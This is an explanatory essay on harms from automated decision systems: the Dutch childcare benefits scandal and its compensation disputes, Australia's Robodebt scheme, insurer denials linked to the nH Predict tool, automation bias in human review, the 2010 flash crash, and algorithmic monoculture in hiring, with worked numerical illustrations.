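The government decided not to appeal against the Overijssel judgment because it did not want to face a wronged parent in court. But in a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, it reserved the right to contest one of the legal points in future cases.

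Oversight from outside the tax authority also failed. Amnesty International found that responsibility for this oversight was fragmented and that no body had binding powers to protect human rights. Politicians, journalists and regulators could not get meaningful information about the model or even learn that it existed. The tax authority itself had not assessed the risk of discrimination before it started using the system.

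However, ministers could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the model. In 2016 and 2017 four public bodies, including the national audit office and the ombudsman, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017 the ombudsman also published a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families who received childcare benefit. These warnings were about debts and unfair procedures, which ministers could have addressed without looking at any software.

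The affair became widely known in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and for many years had no chance to prove their innocence. The whole cabinet resigned the following month. In February 2024 the report of a second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), blamed parliament, the government and the courts.

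### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International calls the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the affair, and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination. A rough way to separate the causes is to write the total amount that parents had to repay as

$$H = N \times p \times L$$

where N is the number of parents whom officials check, p is the share of checks that end in a demand for repayment, and L is the average demand. The model affects who is among the N parents, and possibly also p. The law and the way officials apply it determine most of L.

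The table uses invented figures for 1,000 checks. It assumes that officials find an error in 10% of applications chosen at random and in 30% of those the model selects. The average repayment is €500 if parents return only what they were not entitled to, and €10,000 if they must return everything.

| How the authority selects | What parents must return | Parents who must repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
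| At random | The excess | 100 | €50,000 |
| With the model | The excess | 300 | €150,000 |
| At random | Everything | 100 | €1,000,000 |
| With the model | Everything | 300 | €3,000,000 |

With these figures, the model triples the total and the strict rule multiplies it by 20. The real ratios may have been very different. Still, the example shows why a more accurate model would not have solved the problem. A model that was better at finding small errors would have led to ruinous demands on more families.

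The dates also suggest that the law and its enforcement did more of the damage than the model. The model began scoring applications in 2013, so it could not have selected the original applications in the Rotterdam case, which concerned 2009 to 2011. Families were getting into trouble before the model existed, and officials could find more such families without it by searching by nationality.

The model probably explains a modest part of the total harm and a larger part of its unequal distribution. In 2021 the cabinet admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to face an investigation, though this could reflect officials' own searches as well as the model. Selection also did harm by itself, because it stopped a family's payments before anyone had found an error. Low-income families depended most on those payments, and ethnic minorities are over-represented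 among low-income families.

Amnesty International asked the government to ban nationality and its proxies from risk scores, to stop using self-learning algorithms for decisions with serious consequences, and to keep opaque systems out of fraud detection. In May 2026 a commission went further and urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline on NL Times' topic page *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

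A halt would stop a biased score from deciding who gets checked, but it would not reduce what parents owe after an error. Officials who still had to choose whom to check might also go back to searches like the one for Ghanaian names and files. Choosing some cases at random would avoid that and give a fair estimate of how often each group makes mistakes.

### Paying the parents back

After the parliamentary report of 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. About 69,000 people applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government recognised over 43,000 of them as victims, according to the Dutch government's web page *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*. The victims got back the money the authority had wrongly reclaimed, along with damages and help with their debts.

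For some parents this fell far short of their losses. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, a government update from early 2026, put the average payment after assessment at just over €40,000. About 19,000 parents had asked for more, for instance because they had lost a home or a job, and 3,300 of them had received it. The update also reports that about 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee that calculated each family's actual losses. At the committee's existing pace, the last of them would have waited another 15 years.

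The government therefore encouraged parents to use quicker routes. One of them, MijnHerstel ("My Recovery"), pays fixed sums for events that many of the families went through. It requires very little paperwork, whereas some parents had earlier lost a year's benefit over one missing document. According to *Handleiding MijnHerstel* (2025), a manual from the government's benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, parents need not document every event. The office asks whether the event plausibly happened, fits the parent's story, and matches the timing of the tax authority's actions.

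### The missing letter

On 15 June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims, citing seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarised the report in English. By NRC's count, 44,000 people had received compensation, so 20,000 would be about 45% of them. At €30,000 each, the government would have paid these 20,000 parents at least €600 million.

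Most of the argument is about stop letters. The government classified parents as victims if the tax authority had stopped their benefit without first sending one. Without a letter, parents had no chance to show they were entitled to the money, and the government treated this as evidence of bias. But according to NRC's sources, officials warned from the start that the authority had written to many of these parents and kept records of the letters. The ministers responsible knew about the records but did not let the officials who assessed claims use them. The government's audit service later examined the records and found them accurate.

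The sources said that ministers and senior officials feared the state would again be accused of treating citizens unfairly. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but replied that nobody could reach a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file. It also said that the government had decided to give priority to what parents told it because there had been a "widely shared assumption" at the start that the letter records were incomplete.

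The state paid one family more than €690,000, and two of the children, now adults, later sued for more. Welingelichte Kringen's *Hoofdprijs* reports that the district court of Midden-Nederland found no bias in the tax authority's treatment of their mother. The authority had written to her repeatedly between 2007 and 2009 to ask for evidence. For 2008 and 2009, she had received almost €50,000 without proof that the children had attended day care. The court held that the repayment demands were high but lawful. The children's lawyer called the court's reasoning too simple and said an appeal was likely.

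In the summer of 2026, members of parliament asked the ministry whether a judgment like this showed that the compensation had been unfounded. In its answer, published by the Tweede Kamer, the ministry said that in 2020 it had modelled its policy on compensation for cases handled by a team called CAF. This team had investigated intermediaries, such as childminding agencies, that it suspected of helping parents commit fraud.

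That history may explain how the criterion went wrong. If officials stopped payments to all of an agency's clients at once, the lack of a letter was a good sign that they had prejudged those parents. It was a much weaker sign for a parent who had simply not answered requests for evidence. The government seems to have taken this proxy for unfair treatment from a group where it worked and applied it to one where it often didn't. Like medical cost in the American hospitals, the missing letter was a poor measure for many people from the beginning, even if no parents manipulated it.

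The letter records would not be a perfect measure either. They can show that the authority wrote to a parent, but not that the parent learned which document was missing. Even a parent who received a clear letter could have had to repay €7,680 over a €100 shortfall. The 2023 judgments depended on whether the burden on parents was proportionate, and a letter doesn't establish that. Some of the 20,000 may therefore have had another claim to compensation, although NRC's sources evidently did not think most of them did.

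A generous criterion can also be sensible when records are poor. Suppose that 24,000 of the 44,000 parents were victims and 20,000 were not, and that nobody can tell them apart. Paying all of them is better than paying none if

$$24{,}000 \times a > 20{,}000 \times b$$

where a is the harm of refusing a real victim and b is the harm of paying someone who was not one. This holds whenever a is more than 0.83 times b. After what the state had done to these families, most people would probably consider refusing a real victim much worse than overpaying someone else.

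But that argument holds only if nobody can tell the two groups apart, and the letter records would have helped distinguish them. If NRC's sources are right, ministers kept a simple test after officials had told them it was giving wrong answers, as their predecessors had kept the harsh repayment rules. The harm differed greatly, since taxpayers can absorb an overpayment far more easily than a poor family can absorb a false accusation. But in both periods, the people in charge avoided looking because correcting the error would have hurt them. Before 2018 it would have reduced the money recovered, and after 2020 it would have let critics say that ministers had learned nothing.

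### The rulings of late 2026

Some parents still could not find out what the tax authority had recorded about them. One woman asked for the compensation owed to people wrongly labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. The benefits office refused because it found no such label in its systems, and she objected that she could not check this.

On 25 November 2026 the Council of State gave an interim ruling in her case, summarised in *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie* (Raad van State, 2026). The office does not have to hand over the whole debt collection file, but it can't simply state that there was no label. If the file shows that the authority refused a parent an instalment plan for some other reason, the office must provide that information. If the file contains nothing about instalments, the office must explain which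 systems it searched and how. The court gave the office ten weeks to investigate and make a new decision.

On the same day, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one mother's children. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* quotes the court's explanation. The rules on childcare benefit protect the parent who applies, so the state's liability to the mother did not automatically extend to her children. But the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to consider children's interests in every decision that affects them. Over eight benefit years, the authority had reclaimed large sums from this mother and deducted debts from her other benefits, including her rent and health insurance benefits. The court found it foreseeable that this would leave the whole family in serious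 need.

*Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the opinionated news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, gives figures from the judgment. The disputed sums came to more than €200,000, part of which the authority had rightly reclaimed. From 2017 the authority also seized part of the mother's wages, leaving her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. The court stressed that the case was exceptional, so other children cannot rely on it automatically. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government about both rulings on 3 December.

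Courts have also struggled to make the benefits office work faster. Dutch judges can order a public body to pay a penalty for each day that a decision is late. In June 2026 the Council of State set these penalties at zero for late decisions on claims for actual losses, because the office was so far behind that penalties did not speed it up. The district court of Midden-Nederland refused to follow this ruling and in July imposed penalties of €50 a day, arguing that parents would otherwise have no way to enforce a judgment, according to Blik op nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*.

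The Council of State confirmed its position on 2 December in *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (Raad van State, 2026). About 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision on their actual losses, and in mid-August the benefits office was working on only 2,770 of their claims. The office could not tell the Council how long a claim usually took. The Council therefore applied the legal deadline of two weeks, which it acknowledged was unrealistic, and left the penalty at zero until 3 June 2027.

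## Human review in Australia's Robodebt scheme and in American insurance decisions

Dutch officials reviewed high-scoring benefit applications without seeing the reasons for the scores. Australia's welfare agency went further and removed most human review from its debt recovery scheme, which became known as Robodebt. American health insurers say that a clinician makes every final decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, but patients suing the largest insurer allege that a computer's prediction had already determined the decision. In Australia and the United States, the outcome depended on what reviewers could find out and whether anyone acted on what they found.

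### How averaging created false debts

Australian social security payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the earnings people reported with the annual figures their employers gave the tax office. Where an overpayment looked most likely, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year.

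A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated what replaced these reviews. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department ran pilots in 2015 and fully launched an online version in September 2016. Software now compared the figures, and the recipient had to explain any difference. If she did not reply, or simply confirmed the annual figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period her employer had given, which was often the whole year. The system automated decisions using fixed rules, not machine learning.

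Suppose a woman earns nothing for 13 fortnights while she is on benefits, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 over the next 13. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including those in which she had no income. To see what debt this creates, assume a simplified rule under which the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. With an income of A$1,000, her benefit would have been

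$$500 - 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 50$$

She received A$500 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing. The department could add a 10% penalty.

An annual figure does not show when somebody earned the money. The table applies the same rule to three people who each earned A$26,000 in the year, spent 13 fortnights on benefits and reported no income for those fortnights.

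| Actual income per fortnight on benefits | Actual income per fortnight off benefits | True overpayment | Debt under averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$0 | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| A$2,000 | A$0 | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives the right debt for the second person, who had a steady income and concealed it. But it charges the first person, who was honest, the same amount as the third, who hid a well-paid job. Since people tend to claim benefits when their earnings are low, averaging will usually overstate what they owe. Average income was therefore a poor proxy for the actual earnings of people with irregular work, who are among those the benefits are meant to help.

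### How the burden of proof moved

Before Robodebt, an officer had to establish that a debt existed, but under the scheme the recipient had to show that it did not. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some recipients' employers had since gone out of business. The staff who set up the system left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

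In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Many of the others could have moved house or stopped checking their government messages, and the department had no good reason to take their silence as agreement. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme. The notices did not explain the calculation, and some people first learned of their debts from a debt collector.

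The department also saved less work than it had hoped. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

### What became of the legal advice

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law. The law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, a briefing to two ministers said the plan would need new legislation. One of them, the future prime minister Scott Morrison, approved further work on the plan, including the legal changes. But the proposal that went to cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary.

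By January 2017 newspapers were reporting false debts and the suicide of a young man. The department then obtained a second opinion from one of its lawyers, who wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort but cited no statute or case. Officials gave this opinion to the national ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, but left out the earlier advice that contradicted it. When he pressed them for the earlier advice, they explained the contradiction with a false account of how the scheme had changed. In April he reported that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

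Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled some debts because averaged income alone could not prove them. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the Department of Human Services reworked the individual cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. The government changed its position only after two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019 and the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence.

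Robodebt had human reviewers, but they worked outside the software and reached their conclusions after the debt notices had gone out. Several correctly identified the error, but none could stop the scheme alone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials finalise any draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. It also recommended a new legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review and with business rules that independent experts could inspect.

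### Refunds, settlements and investigations

In 2020 the government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. The government had expected the budget package that introduced Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme.

A class action brought further payments, first under a 2021 agreement in which the government paid interest to some of those affected, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Their lawyers appealed against it in September 2024. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services Australia, the agency that succeeded the department. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered for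 a share. That works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The lawyers expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment would wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

The Royal Commission also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them but later reversed that decision. The agency's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The agency cleared the other four, including Morrison.

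It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It had made its findings on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and key admissions from the investigation were not admissible there.

### Which harms need learning

Robodebt shows that an automated decision system can do enormous damage using only simple arithmetic. After the full launch, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. If the officers had wrongly charged 2% of the people they investigated, they would have made 400 errors a year. At the same error rate, 20,000 notices a week would produce 20,800 false debts a year. Robodebt also removed the step that had kept the error rate down.

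Other harms depend on learning. A policing model that retrains on arrests can reinforce its own errors, whereas Robodebt's rule made the same mistake every year. A learned model can also pick up a bias that nobody wrote into it, as the hospital algorithm did when it predicted cost. Anyone with payslips and a calculator could find the error in a Robodebt demand, yet the government kept the scheme for four years. An error spread across thousands of learned parameters would probably be harder to prove. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's warning that more sophisticated systems could have worse effects, partly because of their speed and scale and partly because they are harder to understand.

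### Predicting how long a patient needs care

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to traditional Medicare for older Americans. The government pays insurers a set amount for each person they cover, so they keep more if that person uses less care. Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it.

Insurers have a financial reason to prefer home care to a skilled nursing facility for patients leaving hospital. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of visits at home. Insurers negotiate their own rates, so their savings may differ.

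naviHealth, which belongs to the same parent group as the insurer UnitedHealthcare, developed a tool named nH Predict. The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. A prediction based on past stays may have the same weakness as one based on past costs, because some earlier patients may have gone home only when their insurer stopped paying.

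For this care, insurers first decide whether to pay for a patient to enter a facility, and later decide when to stop paying. The Senate's figures cover the first decision, but the best-known lawsuit about nH Predict is mainly about the second, so the figures are at most indirect evidence for the lawsuit's claims.

### What the Senate investigators found

The subcommittee's majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold over the same three years. In 2022, CVS refused requests for care after a hospital stay at about three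 times its overall rate, and Humana at more than 16 times its overall rate.

UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its review process during this period. When it tested one model in early 2021, staff handled cases faster and refused more of them. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra refusals were due to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That is possible, but only a fresh review of those cases could show whether the refusals were right. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month. In December 2022 a working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed.

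The documents also link nH Predict to admission decisions. A January 2022 company presentation described an employee using it "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement" while the patient was still in hospital. The investigators did not establish how many refusals the tool caused, but they called the data troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible. Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions for its reviewers. The investigators had no evidence of how much Humana used automation to refuse care, so its case suggests that instructions to staff could have a similar effect.

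Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), one from each party, wrote to UnitedHealthcare in July about newer figures from the health department's inspector general. In June 2024 the company refused 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, slightly more than the 12.6% it refused in 2022. It also refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. When naviHealth handled requests to admit nursing home residents to skilled nursing care, its refusal rate was nearly 50% higher than that of other insurers.

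### What successful appeals can prove

UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the refusals for skilled nursing facilities that patients or their doctors appealed. This rate covers only appealed refusals, so it doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. The same limit applies to the "90% error rate" that posts on social media have attributed to nH Predict. That figure comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

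By the lawsuit's figures, patients would appeal against 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 times. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow this range, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. This is the problem of selective labels again, since the insurer learns whether a denial was wrong only if somebody contests it.

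The health department's inspector general came closer to a real error rate by auditing a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019. The reviewers concluded that 13% of them should have been approved. The sample covered many kinds of care and several insurers, so this figure is not an error rate for nH Predict either, but it shows how far the results of appeals can differ from those of an audit.

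*Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives another reason for the high reversal rate. If the insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there can lower the plan's public quality rating. The insurer may therefore prefer to give in early, particularly if it expects few appeals. This would explain the reversals without showing that the original refusals were sound. A patient who did not know that an appeal was likely to succeed would still have gone without care or paid for it.

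### The lawsuit and Medicare's own pilot

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, and his estate is the lead plaintiff in a class action against the company. The complaint alleges that the company used nH Predict to override doctors' judgement.

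UnitedHealth, the parent company, denies that the tool decides coverage. It has described the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need, and says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. All three insurers in the Senate investigation said human reviewers had to make the final decision to deny coverage.

The most serious allegation concerns the staff who managed patients' stays. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Even if the target applied to an average, an employee who allowed one patient five extra days would have had to shorten other patients' stays to make up for it. A doctor could still have signed every denial. The subcommittee was more cautious, finding that employees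 may have felt pressure to follow the machine's recommendations.

No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court later ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, how the company oversaw its use of AI, and whether it had designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. The court refused the plaintiffs' request for documents about employee incentives for using the tool, which could have helped to test the claim about the 1% target, but allowed them some material on staff training.

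In January 2026, Medicare began a six-year pilot of AI review in six states, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies use AI to help review requests in traditional Medicare for a limited list of services, including skin substitutes and some knee surgery. Only a licensed clinician may refuse payment. The companies receive a share of the money they save Medicare, so they have a financial reason to refuse care, much as the Dutch tax authority had one to find fraud.

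### When people correct a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite having reason to doubt it. A reviewer may accept a wrong answer, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. This bias may partly explain why the hospital doctors barely changed the effect of the cost-based scores, though they may also have lacked the information to do better.

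Adding a reviewer can even make decisions worse. Let e be the share of cases the model gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The final error rate is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases. A reviewer who corrects 30% of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct answers raises the error rate to 11.5%. One who corrects 60% and overturns 2% lowers it from 10% to 5.8%. Both reviewers would satisfy a rule that only requires a person to approve each decision.

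In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a language model to doctors in Pakistan who had all received training in the use of AI. Those who saw sound advice scored about 85%, while those who saw deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%. The training therefore did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice. The trial had only 44 participants, and they worked on written cases, so the effect in a clinic could be larger or smaller.

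In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment that Beck, Eckman and colleagues published the same year, 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Some had to supply a correction whenever they found an error, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. Insurance doctors differ from participants in an online study, but they face the same kind of extra work if a denial takes one click and an approval takes a page of justification.

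In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works. His argument is relevant to the legal requirements for human oversight that several governments have since adopted.

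The human reviews used before Robodebt clearly protected people, because compliance officers gathered new evidence from recipients and employers and could find out that there was no debt. That is a different job from approving a score, so the success of these reviews does little to undermine Green's criticism. The criticism applies more strongly to a reviewer who sees only what the model has already processed.

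To correct a model, a reviewer needs enough time to examine the case. A lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second, too fast to read them. The reviewer also needs the reasons for the recommendation and the patient's or claimant's own evidence, among other information. The reviewer must have real authority to change the result, which the Australian tribunal members lacked because they could cancel one debt but not stop the department from issuing more like it. Finally, the reviewer must be able to disagree without being penalized, which would be impossible if managers enforced a 1% target.

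An insurer could test how much predictions influence its reviewers by having some doctors decide a random sample of cases before seeing the prediction and others decide the same cases after seeing it, then comparing their decisions. An independent panel could judge which decisions were right, including those in cases that no patient would have appealed.

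## Shared models in financial markets and hiring

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. A reviewer who checked one firm's trading program would probably not have foreseen this "flash crash", because it resulted from many programs and people reacting to one another. A related problem arises when many traders or employers rely on the same model, because a mistake that would otherwise have been confined to one firm then affects all of them.

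### A selling program that followed volume

At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The SEC, which regulates shares, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, published a joint staff report on the crash that September. According to the report, the company used a program that aimed each minute to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

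Volume was a proxy for how much the market could absorb. Heavy trading often means that there are plenty of buyers, so a large seller can sell without pushing the price down very far. But volume also rises when traders quickly pass the same contracts to one another. According to the CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, much of that day's volume came from high-frequency traders and other market makers moving positions back and forth within seconds. Market makers stand ready to buy and sell, and high-frequency traders do something similar with very fast software. The agency's economists call this trading "hot potato volume". It added to the day's total, but the market had not absorbed a contract until it reached somebody willing to keep it.

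A simple model shows how such a program can drive itself. Let $V_t$ be the volume in minute t, and let B be the volume that has nothing to do with the program. If every contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, then

$$V_t = B + 0.09\,m\,V_{t-1}$$

When each contract goes straight to a lasting buyer, m is 1, and volume settles about 10% above B. When each contract changes hands ten times, volume settles at ten times B, and the program sells ten times as fast as it would if volume were B. If m is above about 11, volume grows without limit. The actual volume during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, although other sellers contributed. The program's own sales raised the volume figure it relied on, just as police patrols add to crime records.

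By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. If it kept to its 9% target, total trading in those 13 minutes came to roughly 390,000 contracts. Yet buyers' waiting orders now covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, and the E-mini had fallen by 5.1%. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and the E-mini rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

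Some individual shares kept falling after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the security's 2:40 price. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors, some of whom had standing orders to sell if a price fell below a certain level.

### How far high-frequency traders were to blame

In a survey that June, over 80% of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the day's volatility. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* lists the broader worry that a shock to a few very active firms could harm the whole market.

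Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, concluded from the E-mini's trading records that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse. They classified 16 of the 15,422 accounts that traded that day as high-frequency traders. Their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts and fluctuated much as it had on the previous three days. The mutual fund company's order was almost 19 times as large, so these traders could not have held it for long. Near the bottom of the crash, investors were selling 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute for good, far more than others were buying to keep.

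The usual behaviour of high-frequency traders did more damage in these conditions. They take the last few contracts on offer at the best price just before the price moves, which in a calm market speeds up the change by a few milliseconds. On 6 May, when few buyers were left, they also sold aggressively at key moments to get rid of contracts they had just bought.

The dispute is partly about the word "cause". The behaviour of traders who acted as they had on 5 May can't explain why the crash happened on 6 May, but it can help to explain why one large order did so much harm. A regulator who wants to prevent the next crash needs to know that too. The evidence also comes from fewer independent sources than it seems, because the official report drew on an early version of this analysis. The trading records are confidential, and Kirilenko and colleagues thought it unlikely that outsiders would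 ever check their results.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Monoculture is reliance by many decision makers on the same model, or on models that make the same errors. The losses of August 2007 are a closer example than the flash crash, which Kirilenko and colleagues describe as a cascade among unrelated programs. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, recount how one or more large funds had to sell shares quickly that month to reduce their debts. The sales moved prices against many other funds that had no formal connection to them but had built similar portfolios by similar methods. People had designed those strategies, so herding among traders does not require AI.

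If ten employers each wrongly reject a good candidate with probability 0.3, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. If they all use the same model, the chance rises to three in ten. The table shows the chance when some employers share a model and the rest judge independently.

| Employers that share the model | Chance that all ten reject a good candidate |
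|---|---|
| None | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 0.07% |
| 8 | 2.7% |
| 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 30% |

If just one employer uses an independent method, a good candidate's risk of being rejected everywhere falls from 30% to 9%. Good candidates average three wrong rejections each in every row, but the rejections are spread differently. When errors are independent, nearly everyone gets a few, whereas with one shared model 70% of good candidates get none and 30% cannot get a job anywhere.

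Real recruiters are not independent either, because they may share prejudices. Suppose that one in ten good candidates has a career gap, and that every recruiter rejects these candidates 90% of the time. The other candidates face a lower rejection rate, which keeps the average at 30%. The chance of rejection by all ten employers is then about 3.5%, thousands of times higher than with independent errors, though still far below 30%. So the harm from a shared model depends on how much recruiters agreed with one another before they bought it.

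### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves, in a model of two firms, that each firm can gain by adopting a more accurate shared algorithm even as the average quality of their decisions falls. This decline doesn't require a failure, such as the algorithm mishandling a sudden shock.

In an example with invented figures, two firms each want to hire one of the same three candidates, and chance decides which firm picks first. One candidate is a star and the other two are equally ordinary. A human recruiter ranks the star first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Recruiters at different firms make independent errors, but two firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking.

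| Who uses the algorithm | Firm A's chance of hiring the star | Firm B's chance | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.25% | 41.25% | 82.5% |
| Only firm A | 47.5% | 38% | 85.5% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and both do worse than if neither had. When they share a ranking, they both miss the star candidate whenever the algorithm ranks her last, which happens 20% of the time. Two separate recruiters both miss her only 17.5% of the time, because the second may notice her after the first has passed her over.

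The result depends on which errors the algorithm removes. If it ranked the star last only 15% of the time, two firms that shared it would hire her 85% of the time, and sharing it would be an improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the harmful case arises under natural conditions in many standard models, but they don't claim that it always does.

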